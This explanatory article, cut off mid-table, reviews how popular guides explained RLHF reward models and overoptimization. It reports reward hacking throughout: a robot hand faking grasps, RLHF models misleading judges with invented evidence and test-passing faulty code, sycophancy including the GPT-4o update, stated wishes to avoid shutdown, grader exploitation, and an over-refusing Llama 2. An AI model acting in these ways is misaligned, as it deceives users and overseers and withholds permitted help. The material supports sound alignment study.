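# How popular explainers presented reward models: Robert Miles, Hugging Face and other RLHF guides

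## What a reward model is and how it can be gamed

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software being trained, called the policy, makes attempts, a rule called the reward function scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. In a video game, the game's own score can serve as the reward function, but nobody knows how to write a rule that scores how well an egg is scrambled or how helpful an answer is. For tasks like these, developers can use a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between outputs to predict the score people would give. Training a policy to score well on such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and developers used it to turn raw text predictors into chatbots.

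A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A policy can score well on the proxy without doing what people want, which researchers call proxy gaming or reward hacking. Most people outside the laboratories learned about reward models from Robert Miles's videos on reward modelling and ChatGPT, a Hugging Face post whose lead author later wrote a book on the subject, and other popular guides.

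### The backflip experiment

Nearly every explanation refers back to a joint experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to any score. The policy began by acting at random. From time to time the software showed a rater two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the rater picked the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare them. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and trained the policy to raise the score that the reward model predicted. These steps ran at the same time, so the reward model kept receiving judgements of the policy's latest behaviour.

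In the best-known result, a simulated hopping robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took about 900 bits of feedback and less than an hour of a rater's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran much faster than real time. OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, a short formula built from backward roll, height and a few other terms. It produced a backflip that OpenAI called "a lot less elegant".

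That verdict is the developers' own, and the researchers rated the backflip themselves, knowing what they were looking for. Contractors given a sentence or two of instruction rated most of the standard tasks, with more mixed results. On the simulated robots, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. On the Atari game Qbert, the policy trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level.

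### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people compare clips far more consistently than they score them. Reinforcement learning needs a number all the same. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

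The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1. The difference is 1 and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

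Training starts from the raters' known choices and adjusts the network so that its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If the rater in the example picked B, to which the model gave a 27% chance, training raises B's score and lowers A's. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, and the zero point is arbitrary.

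The 2017 experiment allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, however far apart the scores are. This assumption accounts for slips of attention, but not for mistakes that a careful rater makes every time.

The single number also has to summarise many things. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert lists honesty, tone, format and length among them, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used to make the choice.

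### The KL penalty

With chatbots, the clips become pieces of text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on a modified score:

training score = reward − weight × log(probability of the reply under the policy / probability of the reply under the original model)

The logarithm measures how much more likely the policy is to write a given reply than the original model was. If training has made a reply about 7.4 times as likely, the logarithm is 2. Its average over the policy's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the original model, and the whole deduction is called the KL penalty. Practitioners call the divergence "KL distance", though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it is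 not formally a distance. The same book describes the penalty as the most popular way to restrain the policy in RLHF as of 2026.

The penalty exists because a reward model learns from a limited range of text. Its scores are unreliable for text far outside that range, and some of them will be much too high. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using a classifier of positive reviews in place of raters. Given a passage from a novel to continue, the policy wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

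The weight has to be tuned for each system because the right value depends on the scale of the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the ChatGPT forerunner InstructGPT, reports poor results at weights of 0 and 2 and the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues had used 0.1 and 0.03 for their summarizers.

### Gaming the reward model

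In one kind of proxy gaming, the policy exploits errors in the reward model by finding outputs that score high but that raters would reject if they saw them. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the 2017 experiment, describes what happened when human feedback stopped early in training. The policy kept exploring and reached situations that no rater had judged, where the reward model had to extrapolate and sometimes overestimated the reward. In the game Pong, the policy settled on hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely without winning or losing a point.

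A direct remedy is to collect new feedback, because raters then see the odd behaviour and mark it down. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up study, found persistent reward hacking only where the researchers had frozen the feedback.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found the same failure in language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained summarizers under weaker and stronger KL penalties and asked human raters to judge the results. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the raters' preferences. One overtrained summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It still conveyed the gist of the post, and the reward model scored such text highly. Training against a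 proxy past the point where real quality starts to fall is called overoptimization.

Mapping that turning point in detail with human judgements is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. They had this model label 100,000 comparisons and used the labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which means generating n replies and keeping the one the proxy scores highest.

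In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α is the early gain and β is the drag that eventually overtakes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000 and confirmed its prediction at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so quality held up for longer, but a larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

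In this set-up, the KL penalty did not improve quality at a given distance from the original model. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping the training sooner would have. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

The models in that study belong to the GPT-3 generation, but newer work finds a related pattern. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons behind the proxy from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 across this 500-fold range. According to the paper's theory, the KL budget, or how far a policy can usefully move, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More data therefore pushes the turning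 point out, but each further step requires a steeply increasing number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference, and the same law held with a slightly looser fit. Random mistakes largely average out, unlike mistakes that raters share. Neither study included shared mistakes, because in both the gold model's preferences were correct by definition.

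### Gaming the raters

When raters share a mistake, the policy can exploit it, which is another kind of proxy gaming. The classic example comes from the same 2017 project. OpenAI wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts through a camera. The policy learned to put the hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, and raters approved. The reward model correctly predicted what raters would choose, so more comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced the trick. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

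Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their study and cite the robot hand as an example.

Language models can game a reward model in subtler ways. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. This is not a clear case of gaming, since copied sentences are usually accurate and the instructions never told raters to penalize copying.

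A later experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), gives clearer evidence. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them, though it had not improved at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

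### Why the KL penalty treats only one of them

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a policy can give three replies to a user's question. The reward model scores each reply, and each differs by some amount from what the original model would have written.

| Reply | Reward | Distance | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible answer | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
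| Gibberish | 8 | 60 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Fluent flattery | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

At a penalty weight of 0.05, gibberish scores highest. The reward model mistakenly gives it 8 points, and a deduction of 3 is too small to cancel the error. At 0.1, the deduction doubles to 6 and gibberish drops to last place. The penalty works because text that exploits the reward model's errors is usually text that the original model would almost never produce.

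Flattery then scores higher, 3.6 to 2.8. The penalty for distance from the original model barely lowers its score, because that model learned from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery. If raters really do prefer flattery, its reward of 4 is also accurate. A perfect reward model would give the gibberish a lower reward but leave the reward for flattery unchanged.

A weight above 0.5 would put the sensible answer first, but only because the example places flattery slightly farther from the starting policy. If both answers were equally far from it, no weight could do this. A heavy penalty also limits every improvement that requires the policy to change.

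An accident in the work of Ziegler and colleagues shows that the penalty has little to do with good behaviour. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that. The output was not gibberish, but it was the worst possible under the raters' instructions.

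Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail even against errors of the reward model if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not rare enough. Some policies then reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so the danger comes from future sources of reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge that "does not repair the proxy itself", and notes that some recent large-scale training succeeds without it. Its example uses fixed rules for the reward, so it doesn't use raters either.

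*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. If raters share a bias towards replies that accept a user's premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training against it can then amplify agreement with false premises. The paper proposes a constraint that keeps sycophancy from rising above the original model's level. Among the policies that meet this constraint, the method picks the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

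## Robert Miles's videos on reward modelling and ChatGPT

The 2021 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* introduces Robert Miles as a science communicator focused on AI safety. According to its description, reproduced on Upcarta, his YouTube channel offers videos about AI safety research "for everyone" that assume little or no technical knowledge.

### Learning a reward function instead of writing one

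Miles turned to reward modelling after a series of videos on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five practical research problems. The series has episodes on two of them that are relevant to reward modelling, reward hacking and scalable supervision. In the paper's example of reward hacking, a cleaning robot rewarded for finding no mess can score well by disabling its vision. Scalable supervision is the problem of how to train a system towards a goal that people can check only now and then.

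Both problems arise again in *Training AI Without Writing A Reward Function, with Reward Modelling* (2019), a video about training a policy when nobody has written a rule for scoring it.

An animated video that Miles later narrated for another channel has an example of why such rules go wrong. Researchers wanted a policy to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the policy wasn't touching the block. When the red block sits on the blue one, that face is one block above the table. The researchers hadn't considered that flipping the red block over would put the face at the same height, and the policy did that instead of stacking.

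Jan Leike, who worked on the backflip experiment at DeepMind, explained the case for learning the reward function in a podcast interview that the Alignment Newsletter summarised. A reward function lets a system find solutions that people would not think of, such as move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against a Go champion. Copying human behaviour would give up that advantage, but hand-written reward functions are often wrong. A reward model can keep the advantage as long as people find it easier to judge behaviour than to produce it, as with a backflip, which few raters can do but almost anyone can recognise.

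The method also lets people choose goals that a ready-made score leaves out. In DeepMind's (2017) example from the racing game Enduro, the normal aim is to overtake as many cars as possible, but with human feedback the policy learned to drive alongside another car instead.

To avoid wasting raters' time, the software in the 2017 experiment chose the pairs of clips for which its prediction of the better one was least certain, as OpenAI explained. Leike favoured collecting new judgements throughout training to correct errors in the reward model.

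That remedy works only after the policy has found an error. According to the same issue of the newsletter, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues tried to find errors earlier by generating imaginary behaviour and asking a person to label it good, neutral or unsafe. They looked for behaviour that was new, that the reward model was unsure about, or that it scored very low or very high, since a very high score can signal reward hacking. Rohin Shah, who wrote the summary, doubted that this would let a policy avoid unsafe situations altogether, because a generator that has learned only from safe demonstrations will not produce unsafe behaviour for people to label.

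None of this helps if people can't judge the system's behaviour. For tasks where they can't, Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, which splits evaluation into smaller jobs and trains a helper system for each. For a long technical report, one helper might check the calculations and another the references, and a person would use their findings to judge the whole report. But each helper needs its own reward model, and Leike recognised that small errors in the helpers could add up to larger ones in the final judgement.

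In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike predicted that ordinary RLHF would start failing once AI systems took on tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably. AI systems keep taking on harder tasks as they improve, but the difficulty of tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise with AI progress.

The animation that Miles narrated makes a simpler version of this point. After the Lego block example, it presents human feedback as a proposed solution and shows the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. It concludes that human feedback is also a "leaky" proxy, much as an exam is for knowledge, because students can cram for exactly what is on the test. The policy will learn to fool the evaluator if that is easier to learn than doing the task.

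### ChatGPT and raters who cannot check

Miles reached a larger audience through Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. By his count, people have watched his own channel for about 773,000 hours and his Computerphile videos for longer than that. Computerphile published *ChatGPT with Rob Miles* on 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The video's description advertised a discussion of how ChatGPT "may not be dangerous, yet".

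Summify's machine-written *ChatGPT with Rob Miles* outlines the argument. It first describes models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, as simulators. Such a model has to simulate a scientist to continue a scientific paper convincingly, and a calculator to complete a sum. Getting a useful answer from GPT-3 often took a cleverly written prompt that made it simulate the right character. Further training has made ChatGPT simulate a helpful assistant by default, though it is not necessarily bigger than GPT-3.

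In this picture, the reward model helps select and shape the character. It stands in for the raters because training the policy takes far more scores than people could reasonably supply.

The reward model stands in for the raters, so it also has their limits. According to Summify, the video's example is the sonnet. A traditional sonnet has fourteen lines, a regular metre and one of a few set rhyme schemes. A rater who doesn't know this can tell whether a poem rhymes and reads well, but not whether it is a sonnet. If most raters don't know the rules, they will often prefer a pleasant sixteen-line poem to a clumsier one that follows them. The reward model will then learn to score the pleasant poem higher, and the policy will learn to write more like it.

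The same problem is more serious for factual questions. A non-expert rater who doesn't look up the answer may prefer a plausible made-up answer to an honest "I don't know". Training on such choices teaches the policy to sound knowledgeable whether or not its answers are correct.

As with the robot hand, the raters' judgements are wrong, so collecting more judgements of the same kind would not correct the problem. For the sonnet, it could be corrected by giving raters a short guide or hiring people who know poetry. The example therefore illustrates the problem well but makes it look easier to solve than it is. Anyone can learn to check a sonnet in a few minutes, but checking a long program or a medical argument can take an expert hours, and for some tasks no available expert can do it reliably.

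### Better scores and worse results

According to Summify, the video then turns to scaling laws, which describe how a model's training results improve regularly as developers add data, computing power and parameters. These results are measured by a score that is only a proxy for what people want. If the two differ, a larger model can do better on the proxy and worse at what people want, which researchers call inverse scaling.

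Summify's example is a code-writing model that introduces security flaws because flawed code fits its training data. This is a proxy failure, but it can occur without a rater or a reward model. A model trained to predict text will continue careless code with more careless code, and a larger model may match the carelessness more closely. RLHF could help if the raters were programmers who noticed the flaws.

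Another example in the summary, a paper on language models' political leanings and stated desires, bears directly on RLHF. The description fits *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) by Perez, Ringer and colleagues. They used language models to write large numbers of test questions and found cases where more RLHF made a model worse. For example, models with more RLHF expressed stronger political views on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

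Those results come from answers to questions, and expressing a wish to keep running is different from trying to keep running. Summify's outline acknowledges this but adds that such tendencies could become harmful if developers build the model into a larger system that acts on its output.

The summaries that Stiennon and colleagues got from overtrained models had already supported the general claim that a better proxy score need not mean a better result. The claim about model size has less support, since larger policies did not overoptimize noticeably sooner in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Training longer against a fixed reward model therefore produces bad results more reliably than using a larger model does.

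### Evidence from raters

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues tested whether raters reward answers they should reject. They first examined five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. In one test, the user responded to the chatbot's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

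To find out where the habit came from, the researchers looked at the raters' choices. They took about 15,000 pairs of replies from a data set that Anthropic had published and used GPT-4 to label the features of each reply, such as whether it was truthful or well written. They then fitted a statistical model to find out which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose a reply.

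For each of 266 misconceptions of varying difficulty, the researchers then compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception with replies that corrected it. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It did much better when the correction included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher almost half the time. Human judges usually preferred the explained correction, but they also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

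The judges did worst where checking was hardest, which is close to what one would expect from the sonnet example. The study also found limits to this explanation. When the researchers used the reward model to select replies, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The models were also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so raters' choices at that stage can't be the only cause.

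Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested something closer to the warning in a 2024 experiment. People accepted a model's wrong answers more often after RLHF than before it. The time limit matters because it let people check only part of each answer.

The wrong answers had also changed. On questions about long texts, the trained model defended them with selected or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. On the programming tasks, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed people's tests but failed on other inputs. Nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone, but training had rewarded answers that looked right, and on these tasks it was easier to improve an answer's appearance than its accuracy.

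The experiment is strong evidence that the effect can occur, but doesn't show how often it occurs in commercial chatbots. Developers can give raters more time, search tools or expert help, and can use automatic checks for tasks such as programming. Each measure changes the conditions that made the experiment's judges easy to mislead.

### The GPT-4o update

A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

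OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

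The checks before release had similar weaknesses, and the new version scored well on several proxies for quality despite being a worse product. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the new version because of the positive results.

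It gives less support to the warning about raters who can't check an answer. Hired raters follow instructions and compare replies to other people's questions. A user who clicks a thumbs-up has no instructions, chooses when to respond and is often judging a reply about their own ideas or feelings. Such a user may reward flattery simply because it is pleasant, without making any factual mistake, and better fact-checking would not change that.

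The case also shows one reward signal limiting a fault that another encouraged. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the fault came partly from the balance between the signals, which a developer can adjust. But OpenAI presented this as an early assessment of several changes made at once, and it published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up data.

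## The Hugging Face post and its lead author's later book

Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explained to developers how the method works, while Miles explained reward models to a general audience, mostly through examples of failure. Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla published the post on 9 December 2022, nine days after the release of ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT to explain RLHF and set out to fill the gaps in its answer.

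Hugging Face hosts AI models, data sets and software. The post is written for readers who already know terms such as "loss function". It recommends three open-source libraries for RLHF; von Werra is the first-named author of one and Havrilla of another. In *Learning from Human Feedback*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Yang credits Lambert and links to the post.

The post divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model to predict text, training a reward model on human judgements, and reinforcement learning against that reward model.

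### A component that returns a number

The post describes the reward model as a component that takes in text and returns a single number that "should numerically represent the human preference". It calls this number crucial because existing reinforcement learning algorithms need one. The post allows the component to be either one network or a model that ranks outputs, followed by software that converts the ranks into rewards.

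The post's step-by-step explanation makes it easy to see where the reward model fits into the system, but harder to see how its score could be wrong. By the end of the second step, the post describes a model that gives any text "a score of how well humans perceive it", but that score is only a guess for text unlike anything the raters saw.

Raters could score each text directly, but the Hugging Face post explains that people's differing values make such scores noisy and hard to compare. Two raters who prefer the same reply may still score it 6 and 8. Rankings avoid this problem. In the post's example, two models answer the same prompt and a person picks the better reply. The Elo system then ranks the models and their outputs, as it ranks chess players, who gain more points for beating a stronger opponent.

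The chess comparison is helpful, but it suggests that ratings are calculated before the network is trained, which the usual method doesn't do. In *Lecture 2* of the later course, Lambert shows the network learning directly from pairs of replies. A chess player earns a rating over many games, whereas a reply may appear in only one comparison. Its score therefore depends mostly on what the network has learned from other replies, and a strange new reply can score highly without ever having been compared with another.

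The Hugging Face post suggested that judging a text might take about as much capacity as writing it. DeepMind used 70 billion parameters for both its reward model and its language model, and Anthropic used 10 to 52 billion for both. OpenAI's pairing doesn't fit the suggestion well, since its reward model had 6 billion parameters and its language model had 175 billion.

According to the Hugging Face post, most applications needed about 50,000 labelled preferences. Collecting these cost less than paying people to write good replies, but was probably still too expensive for university laboratories. The amounts have since grown. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) reports about 1 million preference examples for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, and notes that much of today's feedback comes from AI models. Lambert puts a typical contract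 for human data at about $500,000.

### What the post said about gaming

The post gives its clearest warning when it explains the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. Without the penalty, according to the post, training can produce text "that is gibberish but fools the reward model to give a high reward". This is accurate, and earlier experiments with language models had produced such text. But a policy can also game the reward model with fluent flattery, which the penalty does not reliably prevent. A reader of the post could easily conclude that gaming always looks like gibberish and that the penalty takes care of it.

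The post uses the term "reward hacking" once, without defining it, in a description of the software library RL4LMs. The library's developers had drawn practical lessons from up to 2,000 experiments, including lessons on "handling reward hacking and training instabilities". The reading list describes the paper by Gao and colleagues only as one that "studies the scaling properties of the learned preference model" and omits its main finding, overoptimization.

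The post's section on limitations also says that models can still produce harmful or false text without expressing any uncertainty, that human data is expensive, and that raters often disagree. It warns that RLHF is "only as good as the quality of its human annotations", which comes close to the problem of gaming the raters, but it doesn't explain that training can magnify a rater's mistake.

The post describes a partial remedy for gaming but doesn't connect it to the problem. Developers can keep collecting judgements as the policy changes and use them to update the reward model, which Anthropic calls iterated online RLHF. The post presents this as an optional extension that creates complex dynamics between the policy and the reward model.

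The online text has changed since 2022. The reading list now includes Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and the post now includes thanks to a reader who pointed out an error in the KL term, its diagram and its description. The sentence about gibberish is part of that description, so its original wording may have been different.

The brief treatment is understandable, since the post was an introduction to how RLHF works, the paper by Gao and colleagues was only two months old, and the post's authors acknowledged that much of the design was unexplored. But Stiennon and colleagues had already demonstrated overoptimization in 2020, and Anthropic had measured a version of it in April 2022. Both papers are on the post's reading list, described only as applications of RLHF.

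### Whether one number can represent preferences

Less than a year later, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) questioned the reward score in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, which traced RLHF to philosophy, economics, control engineering and reinforcement learning. In Lambert's later summary of the argument, RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable although they are different. A cost in control engineering is measurable, such as the energy a motor uses. A reward is a signal for an algorithm to maximize. A preference belongs to a person and can change with the situation.

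The mathematical guarantees of reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward function. RLHF uses the same algorithms with a learned, imperfect one, so people might not like the result even if the policy were guaranteed to reach the highest possible reward.

The usual justification for a single number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It applies to a person whose preferences meet four conditions:

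- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the person prefers.

A person whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximizing the average value of one number, called utility. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Raters weigh many qualities at once, and their preferences drift while they work and depend on how the choice is presented. When the options are complex, raters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

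The last point is weaker than the others, because the theorem allows for many qualities as long as the person trades them off in a stable way. Someone choosing a flat, for example, can weigh price, size and location and still rank every flat consistently.

Combining several people's preferences is harder. Suppose three raters compare a short reply, a detailed reply and a friendly reply:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
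|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Detailed | Friendly |
| 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Short |
| 3 | Friendly | Short | Detailed |

Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer short to detailed, two out of three prefer detailed to friendly, and two out of three prefer friendly to short. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because the short reply would have to score higher than itself. A standard reward model trained on these choices gives all three replies the same score, and collecting more choices from the same three people would not change that. It therefore predicts that each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred in every comparison, although the raters split two to one each time.

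Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can always combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. The 2022 post treated disagreement among raters as a source of variance in the data. In the later lecture, Lambert asks whether this disagreement is noise or useful information about what different people want.

A chapter of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, concludes that a model of preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". In Manning's print edition, the chapter is titled *The Nature of Preferences* and says it will explain why RLHF will never be "a fully solved problem".

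Reward models can still be useful, since a single number can predict most choices even if it can't represent all of them. Lambert calls the formula that links scores to choices a useful approximation. Lambert's stronger claim, that reducing preferences to rewards is the root cause of many biases in RLHF, is only partly convincing. Separate scores for accuracy and friendliness would let a developer stop friendliness from making up for a false answer, but they wouldn't help if the raters couldn't tell the answer was false.

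### Overoptimization in the book and lectures

Lambert started his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in 2024. His website calls it the RLHF Book. According to its changelog, he finished a first full version in April 2025. The print edition followed in July 2026. The subject that the post covered in one sentence now has its own chapter, and in the introduction Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

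An earlier online version of the chapter in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* called overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" because the reward comes from a learned model. The current version keeps that claim and adds examples of policies learning to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or to repeat rare words that happen to raise the score. It also quotes GPT-4o telling a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful".

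The risk is "unavoidable" because any learned reward model will have errors that a policy could exploit. The word is too strong for the damage, since a developer who stops training early enough can still end up with a better model than before. Lambert puts the claim more precisely in *Lecture 9*: "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it."

The lecture describes how Anthropic measured the problem in 2022. Researchers split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They trained a policy against the first model and used the second only to check the results. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer raised the score from the second.

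This check can reveal when a policy is exploiting errors specific to one reward model. It is much less useful for detecting mistakes that raters share, because both halves of the data contain them. If raters generally prefer flattery, both models will reward it and their scores will still agree.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. In overoptimization, the policy does get better at raising the proxy, but the proxy doesn't measure what people want, so Lambert calls it a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. That is right when the policy produces flattery that raters like. When it repeats rare words, the problem is partly generalization too, because the reward model has misjudged an unfamiliar kind of text.

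Lambert names the KL penalty as the main remedy in practice, along with more careful data and systems. More careful data is the relevant one when raters reward the wrong thing. The post left out that case, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* now explains that sycophancy can grow when preference data gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to accuracy.

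In the book, Lambert also warns against blaming RLHF for every fault in a chatbot. In 2023, Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert attributes such refusals largely to the developers' caution at the time. If the guidelines told raters to favour refusals, a model that refused too often was doing what its developers had asked for.

Developers can tune a model to win human comparisons even when no reward model's errors are involved. Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between replies from two anonymous models, ranks models with Elo-style scores. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 and placed second. According to Lambert, the ranked version was a special one tuned for the site's voters, with long, enthusiastic replies full of emojis. The version that Meta released ranked far lower when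 the site tested it. The 2022 post had recommended head-to-head matches as a source of reliable rankings, but here they rewarded a style that voters liked.

For some tasks, developers can avoid learned rewards by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on a program. In the March 2026 talk, Lambert described rewards from these checks as exact and said they involve "no proxy objective". *Lecture 9* takes a different view, citing models that exploit test software and graders instead of solving the task. Tests are also a proxy, since a program can pass them all and still fail on an input they don't cover.

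## Coaches, monsters and vibe checks in other guides

Other popular guides each built their explanation around one image, such as a pair of coaches, a monster in a mask or a "vibe check".

### The two coaches

In January 2024, the YouTube channel Rational Animations published *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, which Miles narrated. The video retells the accident in OpenAI's 2019 experiment, in which a bug led a policy to write only sexually explicit text. Its characters correspond to the parts of RLHF:

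| Character | Technical part |
|---|---|
| Apprentice | The policy, which starts as a copy of GPT-2 |
| Values Coach | The reward model |
| Coherence Coach | The original GPT-2, which supplies the KL penalty |
| Megacoach | The training score, which combines reward and penalty |

The story clearly shows that the reward model is a proxy. The Apprentice learns to satisfy the Values Coach, which approximates the raters, who approximate OpenAI's guidelines, which approximate what OpenAI wants. The Values Coach is gullible, and the Apprentice discovers that strings of cheerful words please it even when they don't form a sentence. The Coherence Coach prevents this because it judges only whether text is realistic.

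The two coaches also help explain the bug. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it reversed the sign of the KL penalty too. An example with invented numbers and a penalty weight of 0.1 shows how the two errors combined:

| Continuation | Reward | Distance | Correct score | Whole score reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
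|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Explicit | −5 | 10 | −6 | 6 | 4 |
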